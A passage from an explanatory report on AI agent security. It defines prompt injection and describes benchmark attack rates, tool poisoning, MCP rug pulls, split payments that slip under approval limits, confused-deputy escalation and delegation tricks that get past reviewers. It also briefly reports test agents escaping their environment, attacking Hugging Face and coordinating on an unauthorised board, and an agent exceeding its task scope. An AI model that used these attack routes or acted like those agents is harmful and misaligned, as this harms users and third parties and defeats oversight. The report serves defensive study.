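An indirect injection has occurred when some input *x* in *I*(*a*) has a source *s* in *L*(*x*) for which

*s* ∉ *S* and *H*(*a*, *o*) = 0.

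When the assistant emails the tax return, both conditions hold, because the instruction came from the attacker, who is not in *S*, and sending the return does not help pay the electricity bill. When it pays the real bill by the date printed on it, the electricity company isn't in *S* either, but the user asked for the payment, so *H* = 1 and there is no injection. Siu and colleagues' own example is a recipe that gives an oven temperature. A filter that blocked every outside instruction would stop the agent from following recipes.

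Direct injection needs a different test, because the user is authenticated. Siu and colleagues say an injection has occurred when the agent's sequence of actions no longer serves the developer's objective. In their example, a customer persuades a service agent to explain a pricing algorithm that the developer told it to keep secret. A jailbreak, by contrast, seeks an objective that the model may never pursue, such as helping with a biological weapon. An internal auditor might have good reason to ask about the pricing algorithm, but no user may get help with the weapon. A model that resists jailbreaks can therefore still be vulnerable to direct injection, which is easy to miss when a survey groups the two together.

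No real system can compute these functions exactly. Siu and colleagues call them oracles and use them to specify the information a defence would need. *I*(*a*) is especially hard to compute because it requires finding which passage led a neural network to a particular output. The definition explains why content filters make the mistakes they do. A filter that reads only an email has no access to *o*, so it can't determine whether following the email would serve the user.

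The framework's definitions don't fit another of its examples, in which a recipe page tells a shopping agent which of the user's saved payment methods to use. Siu and colleagues call this a security violation because only the user should make that choice, but they accept that the purchase serves her objective. That means *H* = 1, so the case isn't an indirect injection under their definition. It also passes their general test for a secure action, which requires *H*(*a*, *o*) = 1 and requires each source of instructions to be authenticated unless *H*(*a*, *o*) = 1. Any action that meets the first requirement also meets the second, so the condition on sources excludes no further actions.

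The forged electricity bill is an example of the same gap. A payment to the attacker passes if *H* checks only whether it looks like part of the task. It fails if *H* checks whether the money will reach the electricity company, but the assistant may have no way of knowing where the money will go. One fix would be to require an authenticated source for certain details, such as the payee or the card, and let outside text supply the rest.

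### How AgentDojo tests for injection

*AgentDojo*, the 2024 test bed described earlier, does not need these oracles because its makers plant the instructions and so know the source and intended effect of each one.

Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every attacker goal within each simulated environment. The banking environment has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 cases. The office environment has 240 cases, travel 140 and messaging 105, for a total of 629. The agent can call 74 tools across the four environments.

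*AgentDojo* scores each case on whether the attacker's goal was achieved and whether the user's task was completed. An agent that announces a payment to the attacker but fails to make it isn't scored as hijacked. In the tax return example, both the attacker and the user would have succeeded, because the assistant also paid the bill. An attack that only confuses the agent counts as a failure for the attacker, but it lowers the share of user tasks completed under attack, which *AgentDojo* reports beside the share completed without an attack.

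The success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers try. The original attacks succeeded less than 25% of the time against the best agents of 2024. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites a later program that searched for injections automatically by repeatedly changing them, and its attacks succeeded 71% of the time on the same test bed. The two experiments may have used different models, so better searching may not explain the whole difference.

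Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports a similar gap in tests of small models that researchers had trained to resist injection. Off-the-shelf attacks on *AgentDojo* succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of a set of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen those tasks because simple attacks already worked on them against an unprotected model, so the 10% figure would overstate the rate on ordinary tasks.

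The same researchers found that automated attack tools tend to reuse one trick in new wording. An agent said to have withstood thousands of attacks may therefore have faced only a handful of different tricks, each reworded many times.

### How vulnerable current models are

Published rates for current models come mainly from the companies that make them and from Gray Swan, a security firm that also supplies some of those companies with tests. Gray Swan built its benchmark for indirect injection with several model developers and with government institutes in the UK and US. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 fixed attacks, which its makers selected from a public competition because they worked well across different models.

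Anthropic's July 2026 system card reports how often an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts on this benchmark. The rate was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 5.5% for its predecessor Opus 4.8, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards, while the others ran on public services that may have had some, so the setup didn't obviously favour Anthropic.

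Gray Swan has since published its own tracker. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rates within 15 attempts, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nemotron is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and a company that hosts such a model must add any further protection itself. Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings.

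TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that, in OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Sol was the least resistant of the three in these tests but the most resistant in Gray Swan's, so a ranking on one set of attacks needn't hold on another. Direct attacks generated by an automated attacker succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time.

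Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports that OpenAI's newer model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. These are again the company's own figures. The 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks is an improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's only if the attacks were equally hard.

#### When the attacker adapts

A fixed set of attacks gives later developers something to prepare for, so Anthropic also uses attackers that refine their text by interacting with a model. The results for Opus 5, with its extended reasoning switched on, were:

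| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken at least once | Scenarios broken with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 0.56% | 13 | 4 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 14 | 200 | 0.54% | 1 | 1 |
| Web browsing | 129 | 10 | 3.70% | 11 | 0 |

The coding row may understate the risk because Anthropic tuned that attacker on earlier models, which makes it easier for Opus 5 to withstand than an attacker tuned on Opus 5 itself. In other ways, the tests are harsher than real attacks. The test attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker wouldn't know the target's setup and would risk detection with each new attempt.

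The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on the zero in the last row. That result requires Anthropic's strongest safeguards, a scan of tool results and a check on actions. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios. Even with them, zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with a true attack success rate of just over 2%. The computer-use test has only 14 scenarios, too few for a precise estimate.

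A model can also resist prompt injection well in one setting and poorly in another. Without safeguards, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 0.45% of attempts in the coding test and 29.7% in the browser test. Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser, with an attack success rate of 0.93%, but worse when operating a screen, with a rate of 2.25%. Someone choosing a model for the email assistant would learn little from its coding score.

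#### Older results

Anthropic's models have quickly become better at resisting prompt injection. On an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was operating a screen, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. These tests differ from the current ones, so they show only roughly how far the rates have fallen. Anthropic gave Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 the same tests, so the fall between those two models is better established. In the browser, without safeguards, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 31.5% to 3.70%.

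Some older headline figures give the number or share of systems that an attack could beat, not the chance that a particular attempt will work. Chhabra and colleagues cite a finding that 94.4% of leading agents were vulnerable to prompt injection, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites an attack that compromised 31 of 36 applications.

#### From one attempt to many

Success rates rise with repeated attempts, but more slowly than they would if the attempts were independent. On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. Fifteen independent attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Successes evidently cluster, with many attacks working in some scenarios and nearly all failing in others. A defender who finds the weak scenarios can concentrate on those.

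An attacker who plants text on a public page doesn't need many attempts against one person, because many agents will each read the page once. If Opus 5's single-attempt benchmark rate of 0.2% carried over to real use, the text would hijack about 2,000 of every million agents that read it. The actual number could be very different because agents that run on the same model share its weaknesses, so one passage might fail against nearly all of them or work against a great many.

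## Tool misuse

A planted instruction does little harm until the agent uses a tool to act on it. Injected text is the usual cause of tool misuse, but a permitted call can also do harm if the tool is malicious, the model makes a mistake, or several calls that are harmless alone cause harm together.

### Two meanings of the term

Chhabra and colleagues use "tool misuse" in their survey's introduction to mean the abuse of an agent's own connections, such as its access to a calendar. Their later "tool abuse" category mostly covers the hacking agents described earlier. They contrast this category with prompt injection, which requires an outsider to manipulate the model, because in tool abuse the agent itself finds and carries out the attack.

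Only the first meaning matters for enforcing limits on agents. The owner of an email assistant wants it to stay within limits, and so has good reason to install a check on transfers. Someone who runs an agent to break into websites would remove such a check, so protection has to come from the model's maker or from the websites' own security. *A Survey on Agentic Security* separates the two meanings, listing hacking agents under "applications" and attacks on agents under "threats". It also finds that hacking agents get their offensive capability from the software around the model, and that the model alone often refuses the same task when asked directly.

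*AgentSafeEvo* (2026) makes a similar distinction between types of unsafe behaviour. Its "harmful tool execution" category covers cases where the task has an unsafe objective and the agent takes a concrete step towards it. Tool calls that follow from instructions hidden in outside content belong to a separate category.

Researchers also disagree about how much the first meaning covers. According to Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 risks in agentic AI*, OWASP's list for agents includes the misuse of legitimate tools through unsafe combinations, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reserves the term for errors in carrying out a reasonable plan, such as a transfer to the wrong account, and classifies harm caused by an attacker according to the attack. Sigdel and Baral's *ToolMisuseBench* (2026)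 is narrower still, with 6,800 tasks that measure how agents cope with operational faults such as invalid arguments and changed tool interfaces. EchoLeak could count as tool misuse under OWASP's definition but not under the other two, so a "tool misuse rate" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### What can go wrong in a tool call

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) lists four ways tool use can fail: the agent can choose the wrong tool, pass unsafe arguments, trust malicious output, or combine plausible calls into an unsafe workflow. Failures can also start earlier, when the agent learns what tools it has.

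#### Registration and description

Before an agent can use a tool, the harness needs the tool's name, a plain-language description and a list of its arguments. The model reads the description to decide when the tool is useful, so the tool's author can use it to give the model instructions. Researchers call this attack tool poisoning.

A tool with a harmless description can still contain malicious code. *MalTool* (2026) examines tools that attackers have given attractive names and descriptions so that users install them and agents call them during ordinary work. Suppose the email assistant's user installs a currency converter to deal with foreign invoices. The converter gives correct answers but also sends its author a copy of every invoice it receives. A scanner that looks for planted instructions would find none, because the harmful behavior is in the converter's code.

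#### Selection

An agent with many tools usually picks one by comparing the task with each tool's description. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (2025), attackers can skew this choice by padding a description with keywords or writing a misleading summary. *A Survey on Agentic Security* finds that most published attacks on agents target the model's reasoning or its choice of action.

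The model can also choose the wrong tool when no attacker is involved. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes calls to irrelevant tools and to tools that don't exist. A call to a nonexistent tool normally produces only an error message. Calling a real tool that does too much is worse, such as one that deletes old messages when the user wanted them archived.

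#### Arguments

To pay an electricity bill by bank transfer, the model has to supply an amount and an account number. The harness can check these against a schema, which specifies the form of each argument. This check catches an account number with a missing digit, but not a well-formed number that belongs to someone other than the electricity company. The model may have invented that number or copied it from a forged bill. *AgentSafeEvo* lists misinformation separately from indirect injection, and the forged bill fits under misinformation because it contains false information but no command. Comparing the number with one the user has already confirmed would catch both errors.

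Tools should also check the arguments they receive. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes open-source agents that passed unchecked arguments to simple tools. Attackers could run their own commands through the tools' legitimate interfaces and expose data on the server.

#### Returned results

The usual danger in a tool result is a planted instruction, but a genuine result can also cause harm if the agent applies it to the wrong task. *TRAP* (2026) traces this error through four stages: a real result reaches the wrong task, the agent generates a wrong action from it, the surrounding software accepts the action, and the outside world ends up in the wrong state. Suppose the email assistant looked up last month's electricity bill, which was £90. If that result reappears this month, when only £60 is due, the assistant may pay £90. A scanner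 would find nothing hostile in the result, which was true when the tool produced it, but the payment tool could still stop the error by checking the amount against the current bill.

### Harmless calls that add up to harm

Suppose the email assistant follows the policy from the first section, under which it may pay only saved payees and must ask the user before any transfer above £200. Its maker then adds a tool for saving new payees, so the user doesn't have to type account numbers. An attacker sends the user a forged bill for £540, payable in three instalments. The assistant reads the bill, saves the attacker's account as a payee, and makes three transfers of £180. The policy allows each of these calls. The account is saved before the first payment, and no payment is large enough to need the user's approval.

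*AGATE* (2026) calls this a compositional attack, in which the individual operations can be legitimate and the harm depends on their order, their arguments and who authorised them. *STAC* (2025) studies attacks that build such sequences from calls that each pass a safety check. A check on the email assistant would have to record that the payee was new and came from an email, or add up payments to the same account. Stricter checks on each call would also work, such as asking the user before saving any payee, but they would remove some of the convenience the new tool was meant to provide.

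Data theft often depends on a combination Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The email assistant has all three from its mailbox tools alone, since searching the mailbox brings in both private records and strangers' messages, and sending email lets it communicate externally. The Model Context Protocol blog (March 2026) uses email search as an example of a tool whose risk depends on what other tools the agent has. The trifecta doesn't cover every harmful combination. The three £180 payments required untrusted content and the ability to spend money, but no private data left the mailbox.

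### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) describes three participants. The host is the application the person uses, such as the email assistant. A server provides tools and data, and each client inside the host manages the connection to one server. The assistant might connect to one server for the mailbox, another for the bank and a third for the calendar, each from a different company.

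*Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, describes how a tool call works. The client requests a list of tools from the server, which returns their names, descriptions and argument schemas. The host gives the descriptions to the model. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result. In the email assistant, the model would receive the bank's tool descriptions and the mailbox's results in the same context.

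The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread quickly. Its blog (July 2026) reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits, although one developer can download a kit many times. The tools people use have also become more powerful. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis by Stein of 177,436 tools published in that period, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

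#### What the protocol adds to the risk

Tool calls had these weaknesses before MCP, but the protocol makes it much easier to combine tools from unrelated developers. The March 2026 post on the project's blog argues that risk is therefore a property of the whole session, not of any one server. In a demonstration that the NSA describes, researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the agent to expose the user's WhatsApp messages, even though the trusted server worked as intended.

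The malicious server in that demonstration showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a hostile one after its second use. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) calls this kind of change a "rug pull". The specification allows a server's list of tools to change and provides a way to notify the client, but the NSA warns that users often get no notice or new approval request. Reviewing a server only at installation is therefore not enough.

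Tool names can also cause problems, because two servers can each offer a tool called "search". The specification recommends that clients distinguish such tools, for example by adding a server identifier to each name. The NSA reports that some systems have resolved tool names automatically from public registries, which let attackers substitute their own code for the intended tool.

Servers can label their tools, for instance as read-only or destructive, and a client might use these labels to decide when to ask the user to confirm a call. But a malicious server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files. The specification requires clients to treat labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

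The version of MCP released in July 2026 has a better-supported way for a server to pause a call and ask the user for confirmation. A bank's server could use this to confirm a payment, but the operator of a malicious server has no reason to use it. Protecting users from such a server requires a check in the host.

#### Two measurements

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) compares attacks on agents that use MCP with the same kinds of attack on agents that connect to tools in other ways:

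| Type of attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions planted in a document or other resource | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| Attacks that spread from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| All types | 26.4% | 52.8% |

Attacks that spread between servers show the largest increase, which fits the concern about combining tools from different makers. Attacks through "sampling", a feature that lets a server request text from the host's model, succeeded 67.2% of the time and had no counterpart without MCP. MCP's maintainers have since deprecated sampling, though it will keep working for at least a year. The models in the sampling tests included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, so the table is better evidence that the type of connection affects attack success than of current success rates.

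In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) looked for weaknesses in the servers themselves. He scanned the public internet four times in July 2026, confirmed 640 MCP servers in production use, and ran security tests on 414 of them. The tests found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, and 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a common standard for granting limited access to an account. Across all 640 servers, he counted 687 instances of tools that could run system commands without access controls.

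The OAuth figure may overstate the risk, because a server that offers only public weather data may not need a login, and some servers may control access in another way. The command-running tools are a clearer risk, because anyone who reaches one may be able to take over the machine. Padilla's sample contains only servers reachable from the internet, so the figures don't cover the many that run on a user's own computer or inside a company network. An earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers, cited in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%.

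### Misuse without an attacker

An ambiguous request alone can cause an agent to misuse a tool. If a user asks an email assistant to "clear out the old bills", she may want it to archive the bills she has paid, but it could delete every bill from before this year. The mailbox tool works correctly, and no attacker has planted instructions. A scanner for hostile instructions would find nothing, but a rule requiring confirmation before bulk deletion would still apply.

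*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* finds that the most common form of tool misuse is calling a tool with the wrong arguments, such as sending an email to the wrong recipient. Agents also delete files or send messages as a side effect of legitimate work. The paper cites ToolEmu, a 2024 test in which even the safest agent had tool-related failures 23.9% of the time. Further checks confirmed that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu identified were real-world risks. Current models may make fewer such mistakes, but people give them more tools and longer tasks.

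*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) reports a small experiment with and without an attacker. The agent, based on GPT-5.1, could read and write files, run system commands, make web requests and start automated software builds. Goel ran each of four scenarios ten times without defences and counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond the scope of its task.

In the scenario with no attacker, the agent used the command tool in 40% of runs, although it needed only the file tools. When a file contained injected instructions, 90% of runs were unsafe. Every run was unsafe in the scenario where the agent could reach secret credentials in its environment and in the one where a chain of steps sent secrets out.

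With only ten runs, the 40% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. Using the command tool to read a file is more unnecessary than harmful, but a mistaken system command can do far more damage than a mistaken request to open a file. The simplest precaution here would be to leave out the command tool when the task doesn't need it.

Agents can also pursue a goal further than anyone asked, as Anthropic's coding agent did in the 52 real cases mentioned earlier. In a much more serious case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated over several days on an unauthorised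 message board.

Many threat schemes have no obvious place for this incident because they assume an attacker. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, lists five kinds of adversary: outsiders, suppliers of malicious content, supply-chain attackers, insiders and compromised services. An agent that attacks a third party without being told to is none of these. Kim and colleagues' three kinds of adversary don't cover such an agent either, and *A Survey on Agentic Security* defines threats as weaknesses that attackers can exploit.

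The incident fits better in Chhabra and colleagues' category of autonomous hacking and tool abuse, which covers agents that plan and carry out attacks without direct human supervision. Their examples, however, are experiments in which researchers gave agents hacking tasks. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* included agent misalignment, the pursuit of aims that developers did not intend, in its literature search. Its labels for the affected system, the boundary crossed and the security property violated could describe the attack on Hugging Face without naming a human attacker.

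## Privilege escalation

The damage a misused tool can do depends on what the agent can access. The standard advice is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975. A program should get only the permissions its task needs, so an assistant that only sorts mail should have no access to a bank account.

Privilege escalation is a way around such limits. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* that on computers with several users, a person with few rights may exploit a bug to reach another user's files (horizontal escalation) or to take full control of the machine (vertical escalation). An attacker can also use the rights of a more privileged program. Norm Hardy described this problem in 1988 and called such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of someone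 who lacks it. In an Android example from Ji and colleagues, an app without permission to read the phone's location gets the location through the system settings app, which has permission.

Agents are prone to the confused deputy problem because any text they read can influence what they do. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) identifies the failure to follow least privilege as the main security risk in agents. Other researchers also use the term "privilege escalation", but for three different things: accessing what the user is not allowed to access, doing more than the task requires, and giving text more authority than its source warrants.

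### Reaching what the user may not reach

Siu and colleagues give a formal condition for the confused deputy. Let *R* be the set of permissions, so that (*a*, *b*) ∈ *R* means that *a* may access *b*. An agent that accesses a resource for a user acts as a confused deputy when

(*user*, *resource*) ∉ *R* and (*agent*, *resource*) ∈ *R*.

In one example, an employee asks a company's agent to show all employee salaries. The employee doesn't have access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it does administrative work there. If the agent answers, the employee sees the salaries, even though they logged in with their own account and nobody planted an instruction.

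Siu and colleagues classify this as a failure to check the source of an instruction. But their formula for that check doesn't catch this case, because it tests only whether the system has authenticated the source, and the employee is logged in. Their separate condition on data flows fits better because it requires a permission for each flow from a source to a destination, so it could stop the salaries from reaching the employee.

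Goel describes the same problem in an agent that helps a company's developers and can access all of the company's source code. A developer who can't open a repository can ask the agent for its contents, and so can anyone who steals that developer's password. One remedy is an on-behalf-of token, a credential that lets the agent act only with the permissions of the user it serves. With such a token, the personnel database would reject the salary request. But the company has to manage these tokens, and some tasks become harder when the user's permissions are narrow.

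An agent can also gain authority from a system it controls. Goel gives the example of a coding agent that runs in a restricted environment but can start automated software builds. The build system is the deputy here, and it runs builds with credentials for the company's live systems, so an agent with few permissions of its own can still change those systems.

Other definitions compare the action with someone else's rights. Dehghantanha calls it escalation when an attacker uses the agent's privileges to do something the attacker couldn't do directly. *Conflux* (2026) counts an action as an escalation if anyone whose input influenced it lacks permission for it, so the order of events matters. Suppose an agent is working for Ava, who is allowed to take an action that Ben is not allowed to take. Ben's lack of permission can block the action if the agent reads his input before acting, but not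 if it reads his input afterward.

The *Conflux* definition, applied strictly, would also count paying a genuine electricity bill as privilege escalation. The electricity company influences the payment by stating the amount and account number, but it has no right to move the user's money. A system that recorded the company as the author of the bill would need a rule that lets payees supply such details.

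### Exceeding what the task needs

Ji and colleagues define escalation by the task. Let *T* be the smallest set of actions that fulfils the user's request. An agent escalates its privileges when it takes an action *τ* such that

*τ* ∉ *T*.

Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents, with all their arguments. When the email assistant pays the electricity bill, *T* contains the mailbox search, the opening of the bill, the transfer and the email to the accountant. Forwarding the tax return to a stranger is outside *T*. So is a transfer of the correct amount to the wrong account, because the account number is an argument. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* is similarly broad, and counts both false data and planted instructions as means of escalation.

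Taken literally, the definition also counts harmless waste as privilege escalation, such as an assistant opening one more email than it needs. The formula also assumes a single set, although many tasks have several equally short solutions. The unnecessary use of a command tool in Goel's experiment fits the formula too, but Ji and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that agents escalate only when hostile outside input prompts them to.

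The larger difficulty is that nobody can write down *T* in advance, as Ji and colleagues acknowledge. *Progent* (2025) gives an example in which the agent discovers partway through a task that it also needs tools for reading email and posting to the messaging service Slack. A defence has to widen the agent's permissions when the task requires it and refuse when an attacker's text prompted the request. This is hard because the agent learns what the task requires through the same channel that carries the attacker's text.

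The remaining use of the term concerns how much weight a model gives to text. Developers train models to give the user's instructions more weight than tool results. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) and *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) examine cases where the harness moves text from a low-ranking source to a higher-ranking position. The model may then follow an instruction that it would have ignored in a tool result.

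### One action, two verdicts

The definitions based on the user's rights and on the task disagree about several things the email assistant might do:

| What the assistant does | Beyond the user's rights? | Beyond the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Pays the genuine electricity bill | No | No |
| Sends the user's tax return to an attacker, following a planted instruction | No | Yes |
| Pays a forged bill | No | Yes |
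| Reads a colleague's mailbox with an administrator's password because the user asked it to | Yes | No |
| Does the same because of a planted instruction | Yes | Yes |

The user is allowed to read her own tax return and send it to anyone, so the theft doesn't meet Siu and colleagues' condition. It does meet Ji and colleagues' condition, because paying an electricity bill doesn't involve a tax return.

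The colleague's mailbox and the salary request give the opposite result. The user asked for this information, so reading the mailbox is in the smallest set of actions that fulfils her request. Ji and colleagues' formula has no term for what the user is allowed to do. This is a problem for one of their own demonstrations, in which a guest tries to get a smart-home agent to open a door that only the owner may open. If the guest simply asked, the formula would count opening the door as part of the task.

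Two surveys of the same papers could report very different numbers of escalation attacks, depending on how they define escalation. If it means exceeding the task, nearly every injection that leads to a harmful action is also an escalation, and the two categories largely overlap. If it means exceeding the user's rights, attacks on a personal assistant that has only its owner's permissions hardly ever count. Baek and colleagues, who include tool abuse in their escalation category, would find more escalation attacks than a survey that reserved the term for cases like the salary request.

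The definition also affects the choice of defence. An on-behalf-of token would stop the employee from reading the salaries, but it wouldn't protect the tax return, because the token carries the permissions of a user who is allowed to send the return.

### Permission to call a tool

Developers often control an agent by choosing which tools to give it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that this leaves undecided whether the agent may make a particular call with particular arguments. A customer-service agent may need a refund tool, but that doesn't mean it should be able to refund any amount to any account. If the harness checks only the form of the arguments, the model in effect authorises its own call, and anyone who can influence the model can influence the authorisation.

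Mellafe Zuvic examined the public code of three kits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let developers limit which tools or actions are available, but none by default checks the values in a call against a policy and blocks the call if they violate it. Developers can add such a check themselves, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim that the kits contain a software vulnerability.

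A test of 27 models by the same researcher makes the audit more worrying. Planted text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, twelve cheaper models attempted the action 60.3% of the time, and fifteen flagship models 18.9%. These were attempts in a closed test environment, which no real money or data could leave.

The paper proposes ScopeGate, a gate that runs between the model and its tools. It checks each call in order, refusing tools the policy doesn't list, arguments outside an approved set, and payments above a limit. Actions that would be harmful to repeat also need an identifier that prevents the same request from running twice. Errors count as refusals. In one demonstration, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, while ScopeGate refused the identical call.

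ScopeGate also blocked all 48 malformed or disguised calls in a fixed test, and all 29 unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reasons its earlier calls were blocked. It allowed all ten harmless calls. ScopeGate's developer ran these tests alone, and ten harmless calls are too few to rule out that it wrongly blocks about 25% of such calls. An earlier version had accepted a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value for undefined results, because checking whether that value exceeded the limit returned false.

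The approach depends on preventing the model from influencing the policy. Mellafe Zuvic requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. The email assistant's tool for saving new payees broke this requirement because it let the model add accounts to the approved list.

### When agents delegate

Checking a call against someone's rights requires knowing who asked for it, which is harder when one agent passes work to another. Ji and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated home where several agents share a communication channel. The user installs a third-party web-search agent with hidden instructions to ask for the front door to be unlocked before each search. The search agent has no tool for unlocking doors, but the smart-lock agent does, and it complies with the request. A check on whether the smart-lock agent may unlock the door would allow the call.

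Ji and colleagues found that text planted in the search agent's results could start the same sequence even when the agent isn't malicious, and they reproduced the problem in two other multi-agent systems. They don't report how often the attack works, so their demonstrations establish only that it is possible.

Delegation can make an attacker's request look like the user's. He and colleagues explain that when a coding agent hands part of a job to a second agent, the harness may present the first agent's message as though the user had written it. In one test, a model refused a harmful request that it had read in a file, but carried it out when another agent passed it on. An automatic reviewer, which checks actions before they run, rated the action high risk but still approved it because it mistook the delegated message for the user's consent.

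He and colleagues got harmful actions past the reviewer in all three coding agents that had one, including Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic keeps tool results away from its reviewer, but this protection fails if the harness labels planted text as a user message. A harness could avoid this by recording each message's original source and keeping that record when agents pass the message on.

### SEAgent

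SEAgent, the defence that Ji and colleagues propose, keeps track of such origins. It uses mandatory access control, in which a system enforces central rules that the programs running under it cannot change. The agent's model doesn't take part in the decision. SEAgent works in four steps:

1. Before the agent runs, developers label its parts. Each tool has a label for what it acts on (local, external or physical), what it does (read, write or execute), how sensitive it is (low, moderate or high), whether its output is trusted, and whether that output is personal. Other agents and document databases have simpler labels.
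2. During a task, SEAgent draws a graph of the flow of information. If the search agent sends a message to the smart-lock agent, the graph gains an arrow from one to the other.
3. When an agent calls a tool, SEAgent compares the graph with its rules, starting with the most specific. Each rule describes a path through the graph and a condition on the labels, and the first one that matches decides whether to allow the call, block it or ask the user. If no rule matches, the call goes ahead.
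4. At the end of each round (one user request and the work that follows), SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' context. A memory component selects earlier material that the next request needs and restores the matching arrows.

In the smart-home example, the search agent is unverified and the tool that unlocks the door is highly sensitive. One SEAgent rule blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many agents are in between. SEAgent finds the path from the search agent through the smart-lock agent to the unlocking tool and blocks the call.

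#### Tests against attacks

Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on *AgentDojo* and on InjecAgent, another collection of prompt injection attacks. On *AgentDojo*, the attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that isolates tools from one another, and never against SEAgent.

The InjecAgent results also include how often SEAgent's rules intervened. Ji and colleagues extended this test with attacks through poisoned document databases:

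| Attack | Success without a defence | Cases in which a SEAgent rule intervened | Success with SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the agent to use a harmful tool | 7–22% | 11–17% | 0% |
| Stealing data | 43–46% | 44–50% | 0% |
| Poisoned document database | 50–80% | 53–79% | 0% |

The ranges cover different kinds of harm or data. SEAgent's rules intervened about as often as attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. In many of the remaining cases, the model probably didn't act on the planted instruction, so the zeros reflect both the model's own resistance and the rules.

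These existing attacks weren't designed to get around SEAgent's rules. SEAgent allows anything its rules don't cover, so an attacker who knew them could look for a harmful path they miss. Ji and colleagues also claim complete success against untrusted agents and confused deputies, but their only evidence is the smart-home case. They didn't test direct injection by a malicious user, which they defend against by keeping users' histories separate. They assume that tools are trustworthy, so their results don't apply to malicious tools like the currency converter described earlier.

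#### False blocks and lost accuracy

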